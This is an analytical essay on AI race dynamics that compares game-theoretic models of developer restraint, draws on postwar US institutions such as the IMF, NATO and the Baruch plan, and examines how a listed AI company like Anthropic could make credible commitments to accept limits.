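When one of three developers holds back alone, it achieves only 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. The other two slow down somewhat in response, but this depends on the size of the prize. If the race starts level, they slow slightly when the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, and speed up when it is small. A leader therefore can't assume that its competitors will follow its example.

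### Publishing everything, or auditing everyone

In Gan's model, if all developers published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace a common rule would set, even without one. No developer could then get ahead, and each one's research would speed up the whole industry and add to a single danger that every developer fully shared. Gan acknowledges that publication takes time in practice, that companies would keep some research private, and that foreign competitors would also read the findings. Companies would also resist publishing, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's October assessment suggest.

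Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which requires audits but sets no limit on speed. He concludes that the Accord won't slow the race, because every developer still gains as much by speeding up. Audits could make the race safer, though. If they led all three companies to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 53.6%, a bigger improvement than one developer gets by almost stopping its capability research. This case is optimistic, because the Accord doesn't require companies to devote more to safety.

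With the higher safety share, a common rule on research would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 53.6% to 4.1%. With the original safety share, the rule would reduce it from 75% to 5.8% (rounded to 6% in the table).

### Where Gan's calibration fails

All these numbers come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates of the actual risk. He took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into research, and made the contest strong enough to produce that result. The contest's strength therefore covers whatever the other forces don't explain.

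The result also depends on which of the two forces he removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. In a version where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, those shares fall to 69% and 20%, and the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%.

No contest, however strong, produces the race that Gan assumed if the takeoff period at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, or if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. The second threshold is higher than AI researchers' median estimates of the risk, which are between 5% and 10% in the surveys Gan cites. He argues, reasonably, that the risk during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than estimates that don't assume one. But someone who puts even that risk at 10% can't use his main results.

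Gan's model treats the developers as identical, so it doesn't study a leader directly, but his formula for the prize allows a rough calculation. Another month of head start raises a company's expected value by about 2.5% when all three companies are level, and by about 2.1% when the company is already a year ahead. The gain drops to about 0.5% only when the company has a 90% chance of winning the prize, which would take a lead of more than three years. A lead of the size that AI developers have now would hardly weaken the incentive to compete.

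### When every firm races toward a bad bet

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster. Gan instead assumes that each new developer brings its own computing power, but in his calibrated cases the total risk also rises with the number of developers.

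Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, presumably measured by the number of competing firms. Above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, because a firm that drops out gives up its chance of winning but may still suffer a disaster that another firm causes. They find that consolidation, limits on resources, commitment devices and a cautious public developer can each help in some circumstances. In their model, as in Armstrong and his colleagues' model, firms make a single decision, so a firm can't reward a rival for slowing down.

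*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this pessimism further with what it calls the cancellation effect. Roughly, if a catastrophe would hurt the winner and loser equally, the expected damage is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves only the advantage of being first. The main model has two identical players, so it doesn't cover a leader, but a proposed extension lets them invest different amounts in safety. A player that has invested more sees an extra benefit in winning, which the paper calls the "saviour premium." Amodei's argument that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first has a similar structure. A developer that considers itself the most careful may use this as a reason to stay ahead.

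### Trading technology for restraint

A leader might also persuade a competitor to hold back by sharing technology with it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models such a bargain between two states. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which may produce a discovery or a failure that harms both. After an unknown number of discoveries, one state reaches "transformative AI," which benefits the winner and harms the loser.

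Under the bargain, the follower stops its research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently. The leader is certain to finish first, and the follower gets tested technology for free. Both also benefit from fewer failures, because only the leader is still experimenting.

In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the bargain works only when the follower is exactly two discoveries behind. If the follower is one behind, it has a good enough chance of winning that it prefers to race. If it is three or more behind, the leader isn't worried enough to share. They call this the Goldilocks effect. It requires high stakes in the race for transformative AI and frequent discoveries that are moderately valuable in themselves and each unlikely to be the final one.

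High stakes make the leader more willing to share because it fears losing. Reducing the harm to the loser from 4 to 1 made the leader refuse to share at any gap. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a follower far enough behind gives up without a deal, and if they are worth too much, no deal is possible at any gap.

Paying the follower can fail where sharing technology works. A paid follower that does no research falls further behind, until the leader can stop paying without fear that the follower will rejoin the race. The follower can foresee this and may refuse the offer. Sharing technology keeps the follower close enough to remain a threat. Under some conditions, the bargain holds even when one side can't see what the other is doing.

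AI companies would find such a bargain difficult. The lead changes hands about once a quarter, so the company in second place is probably like the follower one discovery behind, which has too good a chance of winning to stop. A developer several months behind might be more interested. But nobody knows how many months correspond to one "discovery," so the model can't show which of today's companies could make a deal.

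Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, reach a related conclusion without a formal model. A company that doesn't know whether it will win or lose has reason to support rules that limit the race and protect the losers. As it becomes more confident of winning, it may want less governance, or rules that keep others out, for example by restricting access to the inputs they need. The kind of rule a leader supports may therefore be better evidence of its willingness to hold back than whether it supports rules.

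### Why the models disagree

| Model | Large lead | Narrow lead | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The leader can afford more safety | The leader takes few precautions | Restrains nobody if losing is as bad as disaster |
| Fudenberg and Koh | At medium risk the leader keeps racing; at high risk it eventually holds back | At medium risk the leader holds back if it expects its rival to pace later | Makes pacing possible, and rules out permanent racing if high enough |
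| Gan | Not modeled; his formula implies a slightly weaker pull to race | The pull to race is strongest when all are level | Restrains too little, because each developer counts only its own loss |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Concerned with the number of firms instead | Concerned with the number of firms instead | Firms may race even when they expect to lose by it |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Not modeled | Level players race | Cancels out |
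| Stafford and Trager | The follower gives up, or the leader refuses to share | The follower refuses to stop | Gives both sides a reason to make a deal |

Much of the disagreement about shared risk is over what happens when a company holds back. If somebody else will build the dangerous system anyway, holding back only changes who builds it, so the shared risk gives no company a reason to stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how capable the leading firm is, so a leader that slows down reduces it immediately, at least until the follower catches up. A leader has much less control over the danger when several competitors are a few weeks behind than when a single competitor is a year behind.

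The models also differ in whether companies can respond to each other. Gan's developers choose one research share for the whole period, so they can't punish a company that breaks a pledge, and he concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't last. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond at any time, and in their model pacing can last without a government. Being able to respond also changes the effect of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams that know more about each other's capabilities take greater risks. Stafford and Trager point out that information can help in a dynamic model, because players need it to respond to a breach.

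Experiments can't yet show whether being ahead makes a developer more or less willing to hold back. In Fernández Domingos and Han's races, a setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment couldn't test whether a danger to everyone would make the leading player hold back.

The models are easier to reconcile if we separate holding back alone from agreeing to a common rule. A company with a narrow lead has little room to hold back alone, because a short delay could lose it first place. But it also can't be confident of winning, so it has good reason to want a rule that binds its competitors too. A company with a large lead can pause more safely but has less reason to want a common rule. Today's leading developers have narrow leads, which suggests that they should be more willing to accept a shared limit than to pause for long on their own. That willingness could fade if one of them gained a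 large lead.

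## What did the United States accept after 1945, and why?

In 1945 the United States had the world's largest economy, most of its monetary gold and the only atomic bombs. Over the next few years, it still founded and joined institutions that set some limits on how it could use this power. Some models of AI races predict that a developer with a large lead has less reason to hold back, but if the United States accepted limits out of self-interest, a leading company might too. That depends on what the United States actually gave up and what it got in return.

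### What can a winner do with its power?

In *After Victory*, the political scientist John Ikenberry (2000) gives the best-known explanation. He asks what a state will do with the power it suddenly gains by winning a major war. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order that they will support without being forced to.

Weaker states fear that the winner of a war will dominate or abandon them, so a winner that wants to build an order must convince them it will do neither. It limits its own use of power so that others will cooperate, which Ikenberry calls strategic restraint. The result is an institutional bargain in which the strong state accepts limits and gives weaker states a voice, and they accept the order in return.

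Shared rules let the winner of a war spend less on threats and payments, because other states follow them without a fresh argument each time. The rules also preserve some of the winner's position for later. Ikenberry assumes that a state's power will decline from its postwar peak, so it has a reason to write favorable rules while it still can. The United States tried to lock other countries into its institutions while staying as free as possible itself, but it had to accept some limits.

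Weaker states have less obvious reasons to sign. They risk domination by tying themselves to a much stronger state, and if they expect it to decline, they could wait for a better offer. Ikenberry argues that a good institution limits what he calls the returns to power. A party that loses an election usually accepts the result because the winner can't use the office to keep it out forever. Similarly, weaker states can accept losing some disputes if the rules stop the strongest state from turning each win into a permanent advantage.

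Ikenberry thinks a larger gap in power makes this bargain easier. The winner can more easily give up short-term gains, and the others have more to fear if there is no agreement. This is almost the reverse of Fudenberg and Koh's result, in which a larger lead can make a leader keep racing. One reason is that the follower in their model can offer only its own restraint, while European governments could offer the United States decades of help in running the world economy and containing the Soviet Union.

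### Why would anyone believe the promise?

Nobody can force the strongest state to keep a promise of restraint, which creates a commitment problem. Ikenberry argues in *Power and liberal order* (2005) that democracies are better able to solve it. American foreign policy, he explains, is made through an open process governed by law, so it surprises allies less often. An allied government that dislikes a policy can also take its case to Congress, several departments and the press, and may get the policy changed. The web of institutions makes each commitment harder to drop.

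*After Victory* compares three settlements. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain tried to use institutions to restrain the great powers, but most of them were not democracies and could not make convincing commitments. Tsar Alexander of Russia conducted such a personal and eccentric foreign policy that his guarantees were worth little. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies and a bargain was possible, but it failed, and the United States never joined the League of Nations. In 1945 the gap in power was even larger, the main Western states were democracies, and the bargain succeeded.

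Three cases is a small sample, and only the last fits the theory well. Ikenberry attributes the failure in 1919 largely to Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed opportunities. He may be right, but a theory that explains success by a country's institutions and failure by one man's character is hard to refute. The Senate that rejected Wilson's treaty is also part of the open political system that is supposed to make American promises believable. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, points out that Ikenberry concentrates on modern, non-predatory states. We can therefore learn little from the theory about a winner that would rather dominate.

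### The International Monetary Fund

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund. Members would fix the values of their currencies and pay into a common pool. A country that ran short of foreign money could draw on the pool instead of devaluing sharply or cutting off imports.

The United States gave up some of its freedom over the dollar. It agreed to sell gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. Like any member of the International Monetary Fund, it also needed the Fund's approval to move its currency more than 10% from its original value. It contributed $2.75 billion of the Fund's planned $8.8 billion, by far the largest share. It also accepted a clause, aimed mainly at itself, that let the Fund declare the dollar scarce if the world ran short of it and let other members then restrict dealings in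 it. The Fund has never used this clause.

But the United States kept a veto over the most important decisions. Each IMF member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its contribution, or quota. On the quotas planned at Bretton Woods, this gave the United States 27,750 of about 99,000 votes, or 28%. Changing the quotas required four-fifths of all votes, so the United States could block any change by itself. Members have since raised the majority for the biggest decisions to 85%. The American share has fallen to about 16.5%, which is still just enough for a veto.

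The American negotiators also capped their country's possible losses in the Fund at its quota. John Maynard Keynes, negotiating for Britain, had proposed a clearing union in which countries in deficit could borrow much more, with the United States as the main creditor.

The other members could borrow from the Fund, normally up to a quarter of their quota in a year, and were given time to remove their wartime currency controls. They also had votes and helped choose the Fund's directors. These terms alone did not secure Western Europe's consent. The United States supplied about $13 billion more through the Marshall Plan, a separate aid program that was larger than the whole Fund.

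Two later events show how little the bargain restrained the United States. In 1956, after Britain and France invaded Egypt, the American government opposed a British request for money from the Fund until Britain agreed to withdraw. As the Fund's strongest member, the United States could easily use it to put pressure on others. By August 1971, foreign governments held claims to far more gold than the United States had left, so President Nixon stopped selling them gold. He did this without asking the Fund, and it broke the central promise of Bretton Woods. The Fund survived, and the United States kept its veto.

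The United States had kept that promise for about a quarter of a century, a long time for any agreement. But the episode shows that a leader can stay in an institution, and even value it, while dropping the obligation that made the others want to join.

### NATO, and why Asia got something different

The North Atlantic Treaty, which twelve countries signed in April 1949, dealt mainly with the fear of abandonment. By signing it, the United States gave up its long tradition of avoiding peacetime alliances outside the Americas. In 1951 it also decided to send four more army divisions to Europe. This made its commitment more convincing than the treaty alone, because a large Soviet attack would have involved American soldiers from the start.

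The North Atlantic Treaty leaves its members a lot of discretion. Article 5 treats an attack on one as an attack on all, but each member only has to take "such action as it deems necessary." Members decide by consensus, so the United States has a veto, as does every other member. An American officer has always held the top military command in Europe, and the president kept control of American nuclear weapons. After the treaty's first 20 years, any member could leave on a year's notice.

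In return for cooperation, the Europeans received protection and regular access to American planning. They also got some evidence that the alliance was not an empire. France's peaceful withdrawal from NATO's military command in 1966 was probably better evidence of American restraint than any clause in the treaty. President de Gaulle told American forces to leave, and they did. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, Soviet tanks crushed its government.

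The United States did not offer these terms in East Asia, where it made separate alliances with Japan, South Korea and others that left it much freer. Ikenberry gives two reasons. Western Europe had several states of similar size that could form a group, and East Asia did not. The United States also wanted less from East Asia. In Europe it hoped to integrate West Germany, support centrist governments and build a barrier to communism, which it could not do by force. In East Asia it was so dominant that it could mostly get what it wanted without binding itself.

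The United States bound itself less in Asia than in Europe, even though the gap in power was wider in Asia. This is a problem for the claim that a larger gap favors institutions. The claim fits the comparison only if the leader also needs something that the others can refuse to give. Ikenberry adds that even in Europe the actual restraints on American policy were "minimal." The United States made real concessions, but they were small compared with what it gained.

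### The plan to give up the bomb

An agreement on atomic weapons would have required far more of the United States. In 1946 it was the only country with the bomb, but it knew others could eventually build one. A committee led by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked a group of advisers to work out how the world might control the technology. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the thinking.

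Their report, published in March 1946, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that produced bomb material. Countries could do the safer work under license. The report rejected a system in which countries promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked, because a plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, and inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended. Under the proposal, any national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. In the repeated game, this design shortened the detection lag by making a breach easy to recognize.

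The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If a government seized the ones on its territory, other countries would still have plants and some warning before that government could build its first bomb. The United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages. Acheson's committee reassured Americans that the existing plants would stay in the United States during the transition, so the country would be in a favorable position if the plan collapsed, an advantage that Soviet readers could also see.

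President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations on June 14, 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishment. He wanted penalties for violations such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the authority's plants, and he wanted no country to be able to use its Security Council veto to escape them. Under his plan, the steps would come in this order:

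1. Countries agree on a system of control, including inspection and penalties.
2. The system starts to work effectively.
3. The United States stops making bombs.
4. It disposes of the bombs it has, and the authority receives full information on how to make them.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. The details of control would come later, and the veto would stay.

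Each plan left the other side exposed. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb program while the United States still had bombs. If the deal then failed, the Americans would have both the weapons and detailed knowledge of Soviet industry. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The two sides were like the developers in the simple waiting game, each asking the other to wait alone first.

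The dispute over the veto was partly symbolic. Acheson and Lilienthal thought Baruch's penalties added little, because punishing a great power for a serious violation would mean war whatever the voting rules were. But the Soviet Union had a practical reason to refuse, since it was usually in the minority at the United Nations. The United States would also have given up its veto over punishment, but it could then count on most of the votes. It had secured a veto in the International Monetary Fund, where it was providing the money.

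On December 30, 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet support, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and he had little reason to accept permanent inferiority in a weapon he expected to have within a few years. The United States was also becoming less generous, and in August 1946 a new law cut off the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. But even more trusting governments would have faced the design problem. The United States could destroy its bombs but not its knowledge of how to make them, so it would always have been closer to a bomb than anyone else.

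### Letting inspectors into civilian plants

The United States eventually accepted international nuclear inspectors, on much easier terms. In the 1960s it was negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them and open their civilian plants to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that already had weapons would not have to accept inspections.

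West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries objected that this would put their companies at a disadvantage. Inspections would take time and money, and inspectors might carry trade secrets to competitors. American companies selling reactors and fuel would face neither problem. In December 1967 President Johnson therefore offered to let the agency inspect American nuclear plants too, except those with "direct national security significance."

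The agreement did not enter into force until 1980. The United States lists the plants eligible for inspection and can remove them from the list, and the agency chooses which to inspect. The list has contained more than 200 plants, but the agency is short of inspectors and has usually inspected only a few. The United States also kept its national security exemption in a later agreement on wider access.

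This arrangement was meant to remove an argument for refusing the treaty, and it helped to do so. It is almost useless as a check on American weapons, but nobody designed it for that. The United States accepted the same burden as its commercial competitors where the burden was light, and exempted its weapons work, which others feared most. An AI developer could make a similar offer by letting outsiders test every model it sells but not the models it uses only internally.

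### Did the institutions restrain the strongest member?

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by power and interest, think Ikenberry gives institutions too much credit. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, calls Ikenberry's book a "hugely successful first step" but doubts that institutions such as NATO effectively limit a hegemon, a state far stronger than the rest.

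Henry Nau quotes the main objection in *Institutionalized Disagreement* (2002), an exchange between Jervis, Nau and Schweller: institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states." An institution that relies on the strongest state for its power can bind the weaker members but is that state's instrument, while one that doesn't has no means of binding the strongest state. Schweller thinks America's allies trusted its intentions and so did not unite against it after the Cold War. He sees the survival of their institutions as a result of peace among the democracies, not its cause. He also lists American military action in Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, and asks whether a restrained hegemon behaves this way.

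The Suez crisis and the end of gold sales both fit Schweller's argument well. But an institution that can't forbid a strong state from acting alone can still make it harder. After invading Iraq without NATO's backing, the United States had no treaty obligation it could use to get more troops, and Ikenberry notes that it had to persuade its partners one by one to stay. The prospect of this difficulty had not stopped it from invading.

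Robert Jervis accepts in the same exchange that institutions cannot stop a major power whose leaders have decided to break the rules. He thinks they matter earlier, by changing what leaders want and what they are able to do. Officials get used to working through an institution, and groups that benefit from it defend it. Institutions can also affect which weapons a country has. Germany has no nuclear weapons, partly because NATO gave West Germany enough security and status without them, so a German chancellor cannot make a nuclear threat in a crisis.

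Jervis's argument is probably the most useful one for AI, since an agreement could work by keeping certain systems from being built, but it is weakest for the leader. Jervis says American power and insularity let the United States resist much of this influence, and that this helps explain why he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

Nau thinks both sides neglect the kind of states involved. He points out that, by Ikenberry's own account, a large power gap and democratic members make binding institutions likely, so those two factors are the main causes and the institutions are a result. States that share standards for the legitimate use of force feel less threatened by each other's strength. Schweller replies that democracies have followed very different foreign policies, and that he doesn't know how anyone would establish a country's identity or show how it shapes policy.

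The Cold War makes the dispute hard to settle. Western governments had a common enemy, which would have encouraged cooperation under any theory, so Ikenberry says the institutions are difficult to evaluate in that period. He puts more weight on what happened after the Soviet Union collapsed, when NATO continued and the allies did not form a coalition against the United States. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (1998) argues that realists had expected the alliances to decline and had overlooked how institutions bind their members.

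Christopher Layne recalls that he and fellow realist Kenneth Waltz wrongly expected other great powers to end American predominance quickly. But their mistake doesn't prove Ikenberry right, because the United States may have been too strong for anyone to balance against, as another realist, William Wohlforth, argued in 1999.

The order also looked much less restrained to some countries than to others. Critics such as Chalmers Johnson describe it as an empire, and Ikenberry grants that American interventions in Latin America and elsewhere during the Cold War provide ample evidence for that view. The institutions did little for countries outside the bargain. Glaser (2019) similarly argues that the concept of a liberal international order focuses on relations among members and neglects relations with states outside it. An agreement among American AI developers would have the same gap. It might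 work very well for its members and still give a Chinese developer no reason to slow down.

### What do the recent withdrawals show?

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and both withdrawals took effect a year later. In July 2025 his administration announced that the country would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he ordered the country to leave 66 more international bodies, including the 1992 UN convention on climate change.

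In 2002, Schweller proposed a test of whether institutions slowly change what their members want, as Jervis believes. If they do, states should break with them less often over time, even when the hegemon is in decline. If states break with them more often as the hegemon declines, the long-run effects are weak or absent. The recent withdrawals support Schweller's view, but the test requires a hegemon that is clearly in decline, and people disagree about whether the United States is, especially in AI.

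Neither the Monetary Fund nor NATO was on the January list. The United States has a veto in both, and it also holds the top command in NATO. It had only one vote among nearly 200 in the World Health Organization and UNESCO. This suggests that a leader will stay in an institution it largely controls, though these bodies also differ in many other ways, including how much each is worth to the United States.

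The World Trade Organization is an even better example. Its appeals body could rule against the United States, and the organization could then authorize other countries to retaliate. From 2017, American administrations blocked the appointment of new judges, and by the end of 2019 too few were left to hear appeals. This disabled the part of the organization that could bind the United States, which remained a member. A developer could do much the same by staying in an agreement and refusing to approve new evaluators.

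Ikenberry's argument about democracy also looks weaker than it did in 2000. The United States joined the Paris agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. Candidates announced each change in their campaigns, so foreign governments could predict it a few months ahead, but this openness did not make American policy last. Congress can make leaving harder. Since December 2023, a law has barred the president from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress.

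A formal commitment can also survive while trust in it declines. In February 2025, after Vice President Vance criticized European governments at the Munich Security Conference, the conference's chair, Christoph Heusgen, said he feared that "our common value base is not that common anymore." If Schweller is right that trust in American intentions held the alliance together, losing that trust is more serious than withdrawing from UNESCO.

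Ikenberry has kept defending the postwar order. In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive*, he described it as in crisis, with agreements on trade, arms control and the environment weakening, but expected it to last. In *Reflections on After victory* (Ikenberry, 2019), he reexamined his theory in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. The order has lasted in some form for 80 years, far longer than any AI agreement would need to last to be useful. But American restraint has varied a lot, and it has been least reliable where the United States could leave with little harm to itself.

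### Promising restraint before having the power

By the time the United States signed the North Atlantic Treaty, it had been the strongest country for several years, and Europeans could see how it behaved. An AI leader might have to make its promise before it has the power that the promise covers. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the American government could make such a promise. In their scenario, AI might let the United States completely overpower its adversaries, who might attack first because they fear for their survival. Restraint is meant to convince these adversaries that the United States would not use AI this way even if it could. Patell and Guest stress that such a decisive advantage may not be possible.

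They give two main reasons why others might not believe the promise. The first is the power shift problem: a penalty that looks severe today may look trivial to a state once it has become vastly more powerful. The second is the type shift problem: the people in charge, or their aims, may change. An adversary might trust today's president and still worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to either of them. The American record on the Paris agreement shows how quickly such a change can happen.

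A government can try to make its promise more believable by accepting a cost. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | The expense of mobilizing troops |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
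| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers some if it keeps the promise | Assets placed in escrow |

Only some of these change what the state will want to do later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would gain 10 by exploiting its new power and 6 by holding back. If it has already given up 5 to show good faith, it ends up with 5 by exploiting or 1 by holding back, so it still prefers to exploit. An aggressive state would willingly give up the 5 to avoid an attack while it is still vulnerable. If the state loses the 5 only when it breaks its promise, it ends up with 5 by exploiting or 6 by holding back, so it keeps the promise.

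A deposit of 5 that it recovers only by holding back leads to the same choice. Others also already hold the money, so they don't need to be strong enough to collect it later. But a deposit of 5 is useless if exploiting the new power would bring 100, and it is hard to think of a deposit that would be large enough. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals but acknowledge that these costs have little precedent.

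Another option is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make the forbidden act very difficult or impossible. The United States might build AI systems that lack dangerous capabilities, or that refuse to help anyone overpower another country. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Other governments would also have to verify that the known systems are safe and that no secret ones exist. A system that looks harmless might still invent a weapon, or help to build a successor without the guarantee. An easier measure is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how a model should behave. This would be a useful signal, but American officials could have the documents changed.

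Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is very hard to prove if everybody is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power. It becomes more feasible under realistic uncertainty, when an adversary may doubt that such power is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other countries. The adversary may also expect to catch up. It then needs only enough reassurance to make waiting better than attacking, and several imperfect measures together might provide that.

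### Conditions to look for in a company

The postwar agreements that worked had several features in common, and the atomic plan lacked some of them. Each feature suggests a question that someone could answer about a company from its contracts, its finances or its behavior:

1. The leader needed something it could not take. The United States bound itself most in Europe, where it needed willing partners. What does the company need from competitors, governments or customers that they could refuse to give, and have they ever refused?
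2. The leader expected its advantage to shrink. Does the company support rules that would still bind whoever overtakes it, and does it go on supporting them after it pulls further ahead?
3. The others received something of value as well as a promise. Members of the Monetary Fund got credit and votes. Can a smaller competitor or an evaluator point to a decision that it changed?
4. The leader knew the most it could lose. The United States capped its contribution and kept a veto. Does the agreement state the longest delay or the largest disclosure that it can demand? If the leader has a veto, does it cover the very decisions that others need protection from?
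5. Outsiders could see a change of policy coming and had ways to oppose it. Would they learn that the company planned to loosen a safety rule before it did so, and could anybody outside management delay it?
6. Leaving took time or cost something. How much notice must the company give, and what does it forfeit? The answer should hold under a new chief executive, and after a breakthrough that makes today's penalties look small.
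7. Nobody had to give up its main protection before it could check on the others. Baruch and Gromyko each asked for exactly that. Is there any step at which one developer must stop while it still can't tell whether its competitors have stopped too?

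## How does a firm's position differ from a state's?

After 1945 the United States had no government above it, could not go bankrupt and could expect to stay the strongest country for decades. None of this is true of a leading AI developer. Some of these differences make accepting limits easier for a company than it was for the United States, and others make it much harder.

### A government above the firm

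The most important difference is that courts and governments can hold a firm to its commitments, which makes acceptance easier. No court could stop President Nixon when he broke the American promise on gold in 1971. A company can sign a contract that a court will enforce, and its government can bind all its domestic rivals at once. In the earlier example of a repeated game, a developer gained 2 by being the only one to break a shared rule, so a fine of more than 2 would deter it if it were sure to be fined, even if the race ended the next day. If the regulator caught only half of all breaches, the fine would have to be more than 4. The companies would then need to trust the regulator instead of each other.

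A government can also make a company's promises harder to believe. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that a host government can block a product or hinder a company's competitors, and that it currently has options to commandeer the company. He wants governments to give up some of those options. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, mentions Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon over military use. Anthropic had refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Other countries will reasonably doubt a company's promise about how its models will be used if its government can punish it for keeping that promise.

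### Owners and the share sale

When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors who have paid for growth usually dislike delay, but Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its seven co-founders, who jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

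Directors' duties to shareholders are a smaller obstacle than they may seem. Bostrom notes that American law gives even ordinary companies' boards considerable freedom to look beyond immediate profit. Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Shareholders who bought after that warning would find it hard to argue that they had been misled if the company delayed a release for safety.

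Shareholders could still sell, and a fall in the share price would reduce the founders' own wealth, whereas officials who sign a treaty don't usually suffer an immediate personal loss. Each founder has between 241 and 245 million ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, but that still leaves each of them with billions. A long fall in the share price would also make it harder to hire people who expect part of their pay in shares.

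On the day of the listing, Amodei said Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from the more cautious prospectus that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He was at least partly wrong, because Anthropic postponed its next model five weeks after filing the prospectus, without waiting for anyone else. But he also found a claim in the prospectus that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over the work of improving AI. Amodei's proposed speed limit would restrict that work.

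### Do special structures hold a promise in place?

Being a public benefit corporation makes it easier for Anthropic to promise to accept limits, but does little to stop it from withdrawing the promise. Its board must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects, so the board may accept an expensive limit but doesn't have to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike this balance, and in a listed company they need at least $2 million worth of shares. An evaluator or competitor that had relied on Anthropic's promise could not sue on this ground. The board could also argue that staying ahead served the public better, which is close to how Anthropic defended dropping its pledge to pause.

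The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a more serious check. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove four of its seven directors, The Tech Portal reports. However, thezvi notes that one of those seats is more complicated. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, but the directors they choose could. Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes Anthropic's announcement in April that the Trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. If the trustees thought Anthropic was abandoning a commitment, they could replace most of the board, although they have not publicly tested this power in a dispute with the founders.

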